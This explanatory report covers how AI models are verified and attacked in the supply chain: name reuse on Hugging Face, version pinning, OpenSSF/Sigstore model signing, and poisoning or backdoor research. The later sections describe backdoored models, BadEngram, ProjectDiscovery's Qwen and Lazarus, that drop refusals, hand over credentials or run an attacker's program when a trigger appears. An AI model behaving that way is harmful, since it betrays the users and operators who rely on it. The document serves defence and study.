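The web addresses of Hugging Face's hosted apps have a related weakness. Each address joins the account name and the app name with a hyphen, so the app "lee-chat" from account "ann" and the app "chat" from account "ann-lee" would have the same address. If the owner deletes an app that other websites have embedded, someone with the right account name can put a different app at that address. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) examined 938,602 apps and found that about 439,000 would be open to this attack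 if deleted. It also reports that owners deleted 5,069 apps over 30 days in 2025. The attack is only useful when another site still displays the deleted app, so the number of worthwhile targets must be much smaller.

### Why the evidence was worthless

People who downloaded the fake Privacy Filter saw a familiar model name, a detailed description and a large download count. An attacker can produce all of these without the publisher's help, so they are not evidence of who made a model. In the Unit 42 demonstrations even the full name, including the account, was correct, but that showed only that someone controlled the account at the time.

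A model's description is easy to copy. Hugging Face's *Duplicate from openai/privacy-filter* records one user's copy of an OpenAI model. The copy's description still names OpenAI as the developer, and the copy includes OpenAI's signature file, which names an openai.com address as the signer. That file is no more useful than the description unless someone downloading the model checks it and knows which signer to expect.

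Descriptions seem to matter a lot to people choosing a model. In a survey in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), 37.5% of the people who reuse models rated documentation quality as critical to their choice, second only to model size, at 40.3%. Asked about risks, 42.1% were concerned that a model might not perform as claimed, and 18.9% were concerned about security vulnerabilities in its weights or code. Looking for good documentation makes sense if the worry is performance, but someone who wants to steal passwords can copy the best documentation available.

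Google's verification mark on Vertex AI was similarly misleading. It meant Google had checked that the model could run on its service, but a customer could easily take it to mean that Google had checked who made the model.

### Pinning a version

Hugging Face stores each model in a Git repository, which keeps every earlier version of the files. Git identifies each saved version, called a commit, by a hash that depends on its files and the commits before it. A script that loads a model by name normally receives the latest version. Users of Hugging Face's libraries can instead pin the model to one exact commit by giving its hash in the `revision` setting. The setting also accepts a branch or tag name, but the publisher can move those to different files, so only the full hash fixes the version.

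The table compares what Tarnbrook's script would download with and without pinning.

| What happens | Without pinning | With pinning |
|---|---|---|
| A thief with Wexcombe's upload token replaces the weights | The thief's files | The original files |
| Wexcombe deletes its account and a stranger takes the name | The stranger's files | An error, because the stranger's repository lacks that commit |
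| Tarnbrook pins the model after the stranger has taken the name | The stranger's files | The stranger's files |
| Tarnbrook chooses an impostor from the start | The impostor's files | The impostor's files |

A hash identifies the files but not who wrote them. If a Tarnbrook engineer had found Open-OSS/privacy-filter at the top of the trending list and pinned it, every machine in the company would have received the same malicious script. The script fetched its command from another website, so even with the model pinned, the attackers could change the attack without touching the repository.

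If Wexcombe deletes its account, the pinned script will fail, which is safer than running a stranger's model but still interrupts the work. Saraf and Balassiano therefore recommend that companies scan and check important models, then copy them to storage they control. Tarnbrook could keep its copy in the registry and have every training job load it from there.

A pinned model also doesn't receive corrections. OpenAI's repository for the genuine Privacy Filter has eight commits, some of which added formats and examples after the first upload. A company that wants a later version has to choose a new hash and should check the source again each time.

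The first choice therefore needs the most care. Tarnbrook could have followed the link from the announcement on OpenAI's website to the genuine Privacy Filter repository and recorded the hash of its current commit. An attacker would then have had to break into OpenAI's website or its Hugging Face account, which is much harder than registering a similar name.

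## How the OpenSSF model signing standard works

Pinning a version fixes which files Tarnbrook receives, but it doesn't show who made them. OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS, is a standard that links a model's files to the person or system that signed them. OpenSSF developed it with engineers from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) announced the free signing software on 4 April 2025, and the specification of the signature format followed in June. The software treats a model as a folder of files, so it works with safetensors, pickle, GGUF or any other format.

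### From a folder to a signature

Suppose Tarnbrook's training job has just written a finished model consisting of four weights files, a configuration file, a tokenizer and a chat template. The signing program hashes each of the seven files. Hashing a very large file from start to end is slow, so the program splits it into chunks C₁ to Cₘ, of one gigabyte each by default, and hashes several chunks at once. The file's hash is H(H(C₁) ‖ … ‖ H(Cₘ)), where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the values end to end.

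The program writes the seven hashes into a manifest, each beside the path of its file. Without the paths, someone could swap the contents of two genuine files undetected, because the set of hashes would stay the same.

The program then signs the manifest, so one signature over a short list covers all seven files, however large they are. It stores the signature, the manifest and anything needed to check the signature, such as a certificate, in a separate file, usually model.sig. The Coalition for Secure AI rejected putting the signature inside the model because every model format would need its own extension. The drawback of a separate file is that anyone who can write to the folder can delete it.

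Before a serving machine loads the model, it checks the signer's identity, the signature and every file's hash.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) includes a demonstration on a copy of IBM's Granite model. The signed model passed the check. After the tester deleted the model's configuration file, the check failed with the error "Signature mismatch".

An OMS signature currently covers only integrity, one of the coalition's three kinds of claim. The other two, provenance and properties, need extra signed fields. Maruseac and colleagues left room for those fields in the format and described them as future work.

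### Keys, certificates and Sigstore

OMS allows several ways to sign, and they differ mainly in what the signer has to protect.

The simplest option is a key pair that Tarnbrook creates and keeps. Tarnbrook copies the public key to every serving machine and guards the private key, perhaps in a hardware device that signs on request. If it replaces the key pair, it has to copy the new public key to every machine.

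A certificate avoids some of that work. It is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a particular name. The serving machines need to trust only the authority, which can be Tarnbrook's own, and will then accept any key it has certified. Tarnbrook still has to guard a private key.

Sigstore removes the long-lived key. Google (2025) argued for it on the grounds that the average developer doesn't want to look after keys and replace them after a theft. As Meiklejohn and colleagues describe it, signing goes like this:

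1. The training job creates a new key pair, which it will use once.
2. It proves its identity to a provider such as Google, Microsoft or GitHub, and receives a token. A person would log in. An automated job uses an identity that its platform assigns, such as the address of its workflow file on GitHub.
3. It sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, which issues a certificate linking the key to the identity. The certificate typically expires after ten minutes.
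4. It signs the manifest and sends the signature, the certificate and the signed data's hash to Rekor, Sigstore's public transparency log.
5. Rekor records the entry and returns a proof, which the job stores in model.sig. The job no longer needs the private key.

A user can check the signature years later because the log entry includes a timestamp, which shows whether the job signed the model during the ten minutes when the certificate was valid.

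The proof uses a Merkle tree. The log hashes its entries in pairs, hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until one value, the root, remains. To show that an entry is in the log, Rekor supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the user recomputes the root. The user can do this offline and needs only about 30 hashes for a log with a billion entries. Changing an old entry would change the root, so anyone who had kept an earlier root could detect the change.

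The idea for Sigstore's log came from the web. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued certificates for websites, and the response was a public log of every certificate, so that site owners could look for ones they never requested. Sigstore's log lets software signers do the same for signatures made in their name. It doesn't stop bad signatures, and it helps only if the rightful owner of a name looks for unexpected entries. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the manual for the signing software, tells model signers to do this.

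| | Held key | Certificate | Sigstore |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Tarnbrook must protect | The private key | The private key, and the authority if it runs its own | The account or workflow that signs |
| What each serving machine needs | The public key | The authority's certificate | The signer's name and identity provider, and Sigstore's own public keys |
| Record of past signatures | Only what Tarnbrook keeps | Only what Tarnbrook keeps | The transparency log |

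Using Sigstore would also require Tarnbrook to trust outside parties. Sigstore's *Threat Model* considers break-ins at its certificate authority, its log and the identity provider. An insurer may also not want a public log to reveal when it releases models. The software can use a private copy of Sigstore instead, but Tarnbrook would then have to run it.

### A checkpoint swapped in storage

Tarnbrook's training job finishes on a Friday evening, signs the model under its own workflow identity and saves it to company storage. Over the weekend, a contractor who can write to that storage replaces the third weights file with one from a copy of the model that the contractor has trained to approve every claim from one garage. The new file has the right name and size, and the altered model would still do well on the 2,000 test claims.

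On Monday a serving machine fetches the folder. The signature comes from the expected signer and matches the manifest, because the contractor changed neither the signature nor the manifest. But the third file's hash differs from the one in the manifest, so the machine refuses to load the model. An engineer can see which file changed and restore it. The signature doesn't show who changed the file, so the engineer has to check the storage system's access records for that. The contractor can also still stop Tarnbrook from deploying anything by damaging a file each weekend.

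A more careful contractor has other options:

| What the contractor does | What the check finds |
|---|---|
| Puts the new file's hash in the manifest | The signature no longer matches the manifest |
| Deletes model.sig | Nothing to check, so the outcome depends on whether the machine refuses unsigned models |
| Restores last year's signed model, with a known flaw | Nothing wrong, unless the machine also expects a particular version |
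| Swaps the file before the job signs | Nothing wrong |

Tarnbrook can keep last year's model from being reinstalled by hashing the whole manifest and writing the hash into the deployment settings, so that the machine accepts only that release. The threat in the last row is harder to prevent. If an engineer signs on Monday what the job wrote on Friday, the contractor has the whole weekend to alter the model. Signing inside the training job reduces the gap to minutes, but an attacker who controls the job or its data can still corrupt the model before anyone signs it.

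#### An added file

The contractor could leave all seven files alone and add an eighth, such as a pickle copy of the weights, hoping that some code will load it instead of the original. A verifier that checked only the files listed in the manifest would find nothing wrong, because their hashes would still match.

The OpenSSF software detects the extra file because it builds a new manifest from the folder on disk and compares the entire manifest with the signed one. But it skips Git-related files, so Tarnbrook should not let anything load from them.

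A company may have good reason to check only some of a model's files, such as when a hub offers the model in both safetensors and pickle. The Coalition for Secure AI counts being able to check just the version needed as an advantage of the manifest. This is safe if the machine loads only the files it has checked. The simplest way for Tarnbrook to ensure this would be to copy the checked files to an empty folder and load the model from there.

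#### A stolen signing key

If the contractor steals a signing key that Tarnbrook holds, models signed with it pass every check, and nothing in the files reveals the theft. Once Tarnbrook finds out, it has to remove the public key from every serving machine and sign its genuine models again with a new key. A signature made with a bare key doesn't prove when it was made, so Tarnbrook's old signatures look the same as the thief's.

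With Sigstore, the contractor would have to sign while the one-time key and its certificate were valid, or take over the identity by stealing an employee's login or altering the automated workflow. Sigstore recommends two-factor login for every account that signs. If the contractor still succeeds, the log records the signature and its time, so Tarnbrook can reject what the identity signed after the break-in and keep trusting what it signed before. But the serving machines may run the bad model for days before anyone reads the log.

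In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, an open-source project whose software trains image-recognition models. According to *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026), the first malicious releases came out of the project's real release workflow and carried valid attestations. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a stolen token, and those releases had no attestations. A user who refused releases without attestations would have avoided the later batch but installed the earlier one.

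#### An impostor with a valid signature

An impostor can produce a valid signature without stealing anything. The people behind the fake Privacy Filter could have opened an email account and signed their copy through Sigstore. The signature would have matched the manifest, and the hashes would have matched the files.

Only the signer's identity distinguishes an impostor's signature from a genuine one, so the software requires anyone checking a Sigstore signature to supply both the expected name and the identity provider that confirmed it. According to the manual, there are "no sensible defaults" for this step. Tarnbrook would configure its machines to accept only the exact address of its release workflow, including the branch. A looser rule that accepted any workflow in the same repository would let anyone who can add a workflow there sign models for the company.

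This works well for Tarnbrook's own models, because Tarnbrook already knows which identity to expect, but less well for a first download from an unfamiliar publisher. If an engineer copies the expected identity from an impostor's page, the impostor's model will pass the check. As with the choice of repository, the safest source for the expected identity is the real publisher's website.

Later downloads are easier to check. The *security model* of PyPI, the main site for Python packages, explains that a user can trust the first identity they see for a project and notice if a new release comes from a different one. That would expose a stranger who had taken over an abandoned account, if the earlier releases were signed.

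An identity can also pass to a new owner. npm let projects name the repository allowed to publish for them. Nesbitt reports that npm recorded the repository's name instead of its permanent ID number. Unit 42 exploited the same weakness on Hugging Face. npm now cancels any such authorization that it hasn't validated within 48 hours.

### When to sign and when to check

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing a model no later than when the producer stores it in a hub, and again at publication. The training job's signature would show that the files came out of training, and the release engineer's would show that the company meant to publish them. If the two signatures cover different files, someone changed the model in between.

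Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues propose checking the signature whenever a model changes hands: when it arrives at a hub, when a team picks it for deployment, and when someone uses it as the starting point for another model. Tarnbrook therefore needs to check its base model before training and its own model before serving. It should also check the checkpoint that a training job loads when it restarts after a crash, because that checkpoint has been sitting in storage.

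Anyone who changes a signed model has to sign it again. Volunteers who compress open models for home computers alter every weights file, so the developer's signature is not valid for the compressed version. The same happens when an engineer merges a small set of extra weights into a base model or converts the files to another format. In their conference talk *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster*, Red Hat engineers Ayushi and Sharma (2026) listed these cases among the things that still break.

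### How a deployment system refuses a model

If engineers have to remember to check model signatures, they will eventually miss one. Many companies run their models on Kubernetes, software that starts and stops programs across a group of machines. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes an add-on that makes Kubernetes check the signatures automatically.

An administrator first writes a rule that specifies the model's location, its signature file, the accepted signer and the identity provider. Each program that loads a model has a label that marks it for validation. When Kubernetes is about to start a program with that label, the add-on inserts a small checking program ahead of it. The main program starts only after the checking program ends successfully, and a missing signature counts as a failed check.

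The check covers only labelled programs. An engineer in a hurry can avoid it by leaving out the label, and the program will start normally even if its model is suspicious. Kubernetes therefore needs another rule that rejects unlabelled programs. Ayushi and Sharma used Kyverno, a tool for writing such rules, to block any program that refers to an unsigned model.

The check also runs only once, before the program starts. If the model is on shared storage, the contractor could replace a file between the check and the load, much as an attacker could with the Diffusers library. Copying the model to a disk that nobody else can write to, and checking the copy, would prevent this.

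Sigstore introduced the add-on as an early alpha version that allowed only one validation rule in each section of a cluster. Red Hat now has version 1.3.1 in its product catalogue, so companies can get it from a commercial supplier.

### How long the check takes

Signing a model and checking its signature both require hashing every file, which takes nearly all the time. Meiklejohn and colleagues measured the hashing time for well-known open models on a machine with 128 virtual processors and 240 gigabytes of memory. The last column is the model's size divided by its hashing time.

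| Model | Size (GB) | Hashing (seconds) | Hashing and signing (seconds) | GB hashed per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b | 14.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 15.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 28.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 262.9 | 167.4 | 168.3 | 1.6 |
| falcon-180B | 334.4 | 266.0 | 266.8 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2,276.0 | 1,940.6 | 1,941.2 | 1.2 |

Signing a model adds about half a second to the hashing time, most of it spent waiting for Sigstore's log. Checking a signature adds about six milliseconds because it happens offline.

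The speed drops sharply once a model is larger than the machine's memory. With smaller models, parts of the files were already in memory and the computer didn't have to wait for the disk, so a server that has just started would be slower than the figures suggest. Reading Llama-3.1-8B from a disk at 1.2 gigabytes per second, it would need about 25 seconds instead of one.

For Tarnbrook, 25 seconds at each start is a short delay. For the largest model, the check takes 32 minutes, which is a noticeable delay when a company needs more servers quickly. But the 2,276 gigabytes include every file in the repository, and a server that loads only some of the files can check just those. A company could also hash the model once when it arrives on a machine and store it where nothing can alter it, but the company would then depend on that protection until the next check.

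### Three levels of maturity

The Coalition for Secure AI sorts organisations by how much they do with signatures. At the basic level, an organisation treats the model as a sealed package and signs it. OMS currently provides this, which is enough to detect a swapped checkpoint.

At the next level, signatures form a chain. Tarnbrook's signed record would name the exact base model Tarnbrook started from and include that model's signature. The record for any model built on Tarnbrook's would identify Tarnbrook's model in the same way. If Wexcombe later withdrew its base model because of a flaw, Tarnbrook could find every model descended from it.

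At the top level, the signed records contain structured information about how the producer trained and tested the model, and the deployment system automatically checks this information against rules. A serving machine could refuse any model whose training data wasn't on an approved list or whose test score was too low, but it would still rely on the signer to report both accurately.

The levels work poorly when organisations in a chain are at different levels. If Wexcombe only signs its files, Tarnbrook can't learn what data Wexcombe used, however good Tarnbrook's own records are. The coalition says more advanced systems must fall back to whatever they can verify. In practice, a company with a top-level system will often do only basic checks on its base models, if those models are signed at all.

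### Who signs models in late 2026

NVIDIA has gone furthest in adopting the standard. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all its own models in the NGC Catalog since March 2025, and the catalogue marks them with a badge. NVIDIA signs with a certificate that it instructs customers to download from the catalogue's own servers, so an attacker who controlled those servers could replace the certificate along with the model. A careful customer would download the certificate once and reuse it to check later models.

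Kaggle has tried a different approach, which OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes. In the prototype, authors upload a model as usual and the site signs it for them through Sigstore, using the identity of the account, then checks the signature and displays the result. This is probably the only way to get most hobbyists to sign their models. However, a spoofed account would also get a valid signature, so users would still have to read the name beside it. The case study is therefore too optimistic in suggesting that users would no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or a spoofed account.

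Hugging Face has for years had its own signing feature, which lets people sign each change to a repository with a key they keep. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research from 2023 and 2024 in which fewer than 2% of the hub's models used it. On 8 June 2026 the company began letting automated build systems publish models without a stored upload token that could be stolen, according to Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026). The hub receives a verified identity with each such upload, which is most of what it would need to sign models as Kaggle's prototype does.

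Few models on Hugging Face appear to have OMS signatures, though IBM's Granite models do and OpenAI's Privacy Filter has a signature file. *modelvet*, a small tool for checking models, describes the standard as "essentially unadopted" on the hub. *modelvet* is a weak source, but Ayushi and Sharma also write that developers "almost never" sign AI models, and nobody seems to have published a proper count. NVIDIA plans to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). NVIDIA could bring its signing practice to the hub, though that is a guess.

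Other software registries offer some evidence on what raises adoption. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which covered Hugging Face and registries for Java, Python and container software, found that requiring signatures increased their number and that providing dedicated tools improved their quality. Python's PyPI neither required its old signatures nor provided good tools for them. Few people used them, many signatures could not be verified, and PyPI dropped the feature in 2023. npm now attaches signed records by default for projects that publish through its tokenless system. Model publishers have had good tools since 2025, but no major public hub requires them to sign.

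### What to do with an unsigned model

If most public models are unsigned, a company that refuses unsigned models can use few public ones. Tarnbrook might adopt such a rule, find that the best model for reading claim letters is unsigned, and make an exception. After a few exceptions, nobody would take the rule seriously.

In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint advice on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that they tell companies to "establish provenance before behavior". Before testing a model, a company should use signatures to confirm that it received the files the developer published. If the model has no signature, the company should record its integrity as an open risk.

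Their reason for the order is that tests can't show where a model came from. They write, "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." Someone who retrains, merges or compresses a model can weaken its built-in protections without changing its scores on ordinary tasks. Tarnbrook's 2,000 test claims would not distinguish the original from the weakened copy.

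NVIDIA signs its own catalogue and gains if customers come to expect signatures, but its argument holds regardless of who makes it. The advice is also more practical than a ban because it lets a company use the model while admitting what it doesn't know. However, writing down a risk doesn't reduce it, and people will stop reading the register if nearly every model in it has the same entry.

The entry needs to lead to action. Tarnbrook could require a named person to accept the risk, and to decide again when the publisher releases a new version. It could also limit what an unsigned model may do, such as by keeping it away from medical reports until someone has compared its hashes with ones the developer published elsewhere.

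Tarnbrook can still refuse unsigned models on its own machines. After its engineers scan an unsigned download, replace its template and record the open risk, they can sign the folder under Tarnbrook's name and put it in the registry. The serving machines then accept only models with Tarnbrook's signature. That signature shows only that the files are the ones the engineers examined, but this is enough to stop the contractor from swapping one later.

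## Poisoned or backdoored models with valid signatures

A signature check can catch a weights file that someone swaps after signing, but not a change that an attacker makes before the training job signs the model. The attacker may not need access to the model, because changing its training data can be enough to poison it.

### An overwritten training file

Mitiga's *Planting false realities in the AI training pipeline* describes an attack of this kind that the security company investigated at one of its customers. It withholds the customer's name and generalises some technical details. The customer ran a website where people uploaded documents for an AI system to summarise. The site chose where to store each document partly from the file name the user supplied. An attacker supplied a name that pointed elsewhere, and the site wrote the upload over a dataset that the customer used for training.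 The attacker never had to log in to the training system because the website's account had unneeded permission to write to the storage that held the training data.

The new dataset looked much like the old one, but the attacker had changed a small share of the labels, enough to shift some answers in unusual cases without an obvious loss of accuracy. The attacker had also planted a trigger, a rare combination of values tied to one answer. The changed file automatically started a retraining job, and the company put the new model into service. The attacker could then get that answer by sending a request that contained those values.

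Mitiga does not mention model signing, but signing would probably have made no difference. Suppose Tarnbrook lets customers upload claim letters through a similar website, and an attacker uses it to replace the claims dataset. The retraining job would train on the altered data and sign the resulting model. The serving machines would accept the model because the job that signed it really is Tarnbrook's release workflow. Testing the model on the 2,000 test claims would not reveal the problem either, unless one of them contained the trigger.

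Nobody outside Mitiga and its customer can check the details, and Mitiga sells protection against such attacks. But the attack needed only a common web flaw, an account with too many permissions and automatic retraining, so the case is easy to believe.

Attackers have already obtained valid signatures for malicious software. In May 2026 TeamPCP, the group that offered Mistral's code for sale, stole publishing credentials from popular open-source projects and released infected versions through the projects' own pipelines. According to Хакер's *Код червя Shai-Hulud опубликовали на GitHub* (2026), the releases carried Sigstore signatures and attestations from the genuine build systems, so developers saw nothing wrong. Security companies counted between 160 and more than 400 infected packages.

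### How little poisoned data is enough

Mitiga's attacker replaced a whole file, but most people who contribute to a dataset control only a few records. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison because they train on the most data.

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. Larger models received proportionally more text, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data to teach the model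 to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and to behave normally otherwise.

The researchers measured the effect with perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger phrase indicated noticeably worse output. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack did not work. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

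Tarnbrook fine-tunes an existing model, so the team's fine-tuning experiments are more relevant to it. They retrained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests, but mixed in examples that taught it to comply when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference, so Tarnbrook shouldn't expect the size of its 400,000-claim dataset to protect it.

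In some settings, a handful of examples may be enough to poison a model. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that Katie Paxton-Fear of the security company Semgrep needed ten examples to make a model reliably write code with a serious security flaw. The work took about an hour and cost under $100.

The number 250 isn't a general threshold, though. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and so is switching from English to German, which the team taught to a half-trained model in a separate experiment. Anthropic describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviours as low-stakes. Training a model to approve claims from one garage, but only when the letter mentions hail, might take more examples. The largest model tested was also far smaller than today's leading ones. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted at the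 start survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened.

An attacker also has to get the examples into the dataset with the labels the attack needs. A dishonest customer can send Tarnbrook 250 letters containing the trigger, but the adjusters decide those claims and the labelling firm records the reasons. Someone at the labelling firm could do much more damage with the same number of records.

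### Backdoors in a downloaded model

Tarnbrook could also start from a base model that already has a backdoor. In 2026 the security company ProjectDiscovery built one to see how hard it was. Help Net Security reports that its researchers used a public dataset and a rented GPU, the kind of chip that trains models, to hide a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. They ran the model through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, and the trigger caused it to hand over the project's credentials. *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, a second-hand account by slabb, says the attack cost under $50. The experiment doesn't show how many such models are in circulation.

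Schneier (2026), in *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models*, quotes ProjectDiscovery's explanation of how a backdoored model might reach a victim. Many people download "abliterated" models, whose weights someone has edited to stop the model refusing requests, and seldom check what else the editor changed.

If Alibaba signed its model, anyone who wanted the original could tell that ProjectDiscovery's version had been altered, because the weights would not match the signature. But people who download an abliterated model want edited weights, and the editor can honestly sign those as its own work. The signature would be valid even though the model contained a backdoor.

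#### BadEngram

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BadEngram*, put a backdoor into a large model by changing a tiny part of it. The team, from Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research, also tested malicious chat templates. This time it attacked a built-in memory that some recent models use to store knowledge efficiently. The memory is a large table of learned values, which the model looks up using short runs of words in the input. A gate controls how strongly those values influence the answer.

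The researchers used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 176-billion-parameter model that Alibaba released in August 2026. They retrained only the weights that connect the memory table to the main network, or 0.019% of the model. They wanted the model to stop refusing requests when a certain phrase was present.

They prepared one altered copy for each of two public collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench, and tested each copy on requests it hadn't seen in training. All the requests came in a wrapper designed to get around refusals. The table shows how often each model gave a genuinely harmful answer.

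| | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original model, with trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered model, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered model, with trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

Another model graded the answers, and a person who reviewed the altered models' answers to triggered requests disagreed with its grade in two of 165 cases. Without the trigger, an altered model was as safe as the original. It answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original, a difference that could be chance. A buyer who tested its safety and factual accuracy without the trigger would have approved it.

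To find out how the backdoor worked, Fogel and colleagues also built a toy model with 14.2 million parameters that sorts sequences into five classes. The trigger worked 96.6% of the time in this model. When they restored the original memory values and left the trigger in the input, the rate fell to 0.15%, so the backdoor depended on the memory. They didn't repeat this analysis on the large model.

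The results on the large model are less certain than those on the toy model. The AdvBench figure comes from 50 requests and has a standard error of almost seven percentage points. The method also hid the backdoor much less well in an older DeepSeek model to which the team added a memory component. That model gave harmful answers to 23.9% of requests even without the trigger, which a safety test would probably catch. The team also assumed the victim would load the altered files without checking them.

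Fogel and colleagues therefore wrote a program that checks a model's files against the publisher's signed manifest. It accepted the genuine Qwen model and rejected the altered one, identifying the six blocks of weights that had changed. Someone who checked only the memory table would have missed the attack. They say the program can't detect a model that was already malicious when the publisher signed it, or one signed through a compromised build system.

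#### Retraining may not remove it

Training a third-party model on a company's own clean data may not remove a backdoor planted in it. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes an experiment by Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo with a backdoor called MetaBackdoor, which activates when the input passes a certain length rather than in response to a trigger phrase. After substantial retraining on an unrelated task, it still worked about 40% of the time. If Tarnbrook's base model had such a backdoor, Tarnbrook might train the model on honest claims, then sign and deploy it with the backdoor still working.

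### What can find a backdoor

#### Signed datasets

Mitiga recommends signing datasets and checking the signature before training, which would have stopped the attacker in its scenario. The website could overwrite the file but could not sign it as the engineer who had approved the original. Mitiga also advises giving the website access only to temporary storage, a simpler measure that would have prevented the overwriting.

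Signing a dataset doesn't help if it was poisoned beforehand. If someone at the labelling firm mislabels 250 claims, Tarnbrook's engineer will sign them along with the other 399,750. Tarnbrook could have a second person check a random 1% of the labels. That sample would include at least one of the 250 about 92% of the time, but a single wrong label looks like an ordinary mistake. If only ten claims were poisoned, the chance of sampling even one would fall to about 10%.

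#### Comparison with a trusted original

Comparison works best against small, direct edits. In November 2026 Microsoft researchers demonstrated Lazarus, a backdoor they planted without any training by changing fewer than ten rarely activated neurons. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that a change of date could make an AI agent download and run an attacker's program during a routine task. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

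Microsoft's researchers found that advanced AI agents could spot the odd weights when asked to look, but reliable detection required the unmodified model for comparison. Ordinary retraining changes weights throughout a model, whereas the planted neurons show up as large changes in a few places. Microsoft therefore advises companies to compare every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update.

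For this comparison, Tarnbrook needs to know that its copy of the original is genuine, which a developer's signature can establish. The method is probably much weaker against poisoned data, because the backdoor would come from ordinary training and its changes would be mixed in with the legitimate ones. Comparison also can't reveal a backdoor already present in the original developer's model.

#### Behavioural tests

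A tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to come across it. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) allows 10¹⁵ possible three-token phrases. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon describes setting up an automated assistant that sent varied prompts to three models known to contain backdoors and found nothing of interest.

Testers are more likely to find a backdoor if they guess what kind of trigger an attacker would choose. Tarnbrook could set the test machine's clock forward, submit very long letters, and try every garage in its records. Tarnbrook's own long letters might set off a length trigger by accident, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden may avoid that kind. But a trigger that requires two unusual details in the same letter would probably go undetected in all these tests.

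#### Inspection of the weights

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) introduced a scanner that looks for backdoors without knowing the trigger. The accompanying paper, *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), notes that safety training failed to remove backdoors in earlier experiments, which makes finding them more important. Poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, including the trigger, so the scanner extracts memorised text from the model and tests phrases from it. A genuine trigger captures the model's attention and makes its output much less random. The scanner returns a ranked list of suspicious phrases for someone to investigate.

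According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), the scanner needs the model's files and works best when the backdoor always produces the same output. It would therefore work well on a backdoor that makes Tarnbrook's model answer "approve". It would probably miss MetaBackdoor, because the trigger is a length limit rather than a phrase, and it might miss Lazarus, because there was no training on poisoned examples that the model could have memorised.

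The scanner also looks for phrases that resemble the trigger and partly activate the backdoor. But the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted through retraining rarely responded to similar phrases, so an attacker may be able to train a backdoor that lacks this sign.

No scanner is likely to find every backdoor. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan et al., 2026) presents a backdoor for image classifiers and proves that it is undetectable. The proof does not cover language models, but it is a reason to doubt that better scanners will solve the problem there. Since some backdoors will get through, Microsoft also recommends limiting what an AI agent can do, for example by requiring a person to approve any command before it runs. Tarnbrook's human adjusters serve the same purpose, as long as they read the letters before accepting the model's draft.

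### Does signing give false confidence?

Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that current tools can't reliably detect tampering or backdoors in a model, and calls for independent auditors and provenance standards. If nobody can tell whether a model is clean, a valid signature may do harm by reassuring engineers, who may then skip tests or give the model more access than it needs. There is some evidence for this worry. The infected packages in May 2026 looked legitimate because of their signatures and attestations, and customers could easily misread Google's "verified" mark on Vertex AI in the same way.

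Signatures still help once something has gone wrong, because they narrow the search for the cause. Suppose an adjuster notices that the model keeps approving claims from one garage. If the running model passes its signature check and the training job signed it as soon as training finished, nobody changed the files in the registry or on the serving machines. The engineers can concentrate on the data, the code, the base model and the signing account. They would then see from the storage system's access records that the website had written to the claims dataset. Without a signature, they would also have to investigate everyone who could have changed the model since it was trained.

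Signatures also help a company withdraw bad releases. TeamPCP's attack reached two OpenAI employees' accounts and exposed some credentials and a limited amount of source code. Хакер reports that OpenAI replaced its code-signing certificates and warned Mac users that old versions of its desktop app would stop working after 12 June. Tarnbrook could similarly change its deployment settings to reject every model signed after the attacker overwrote the dataset.

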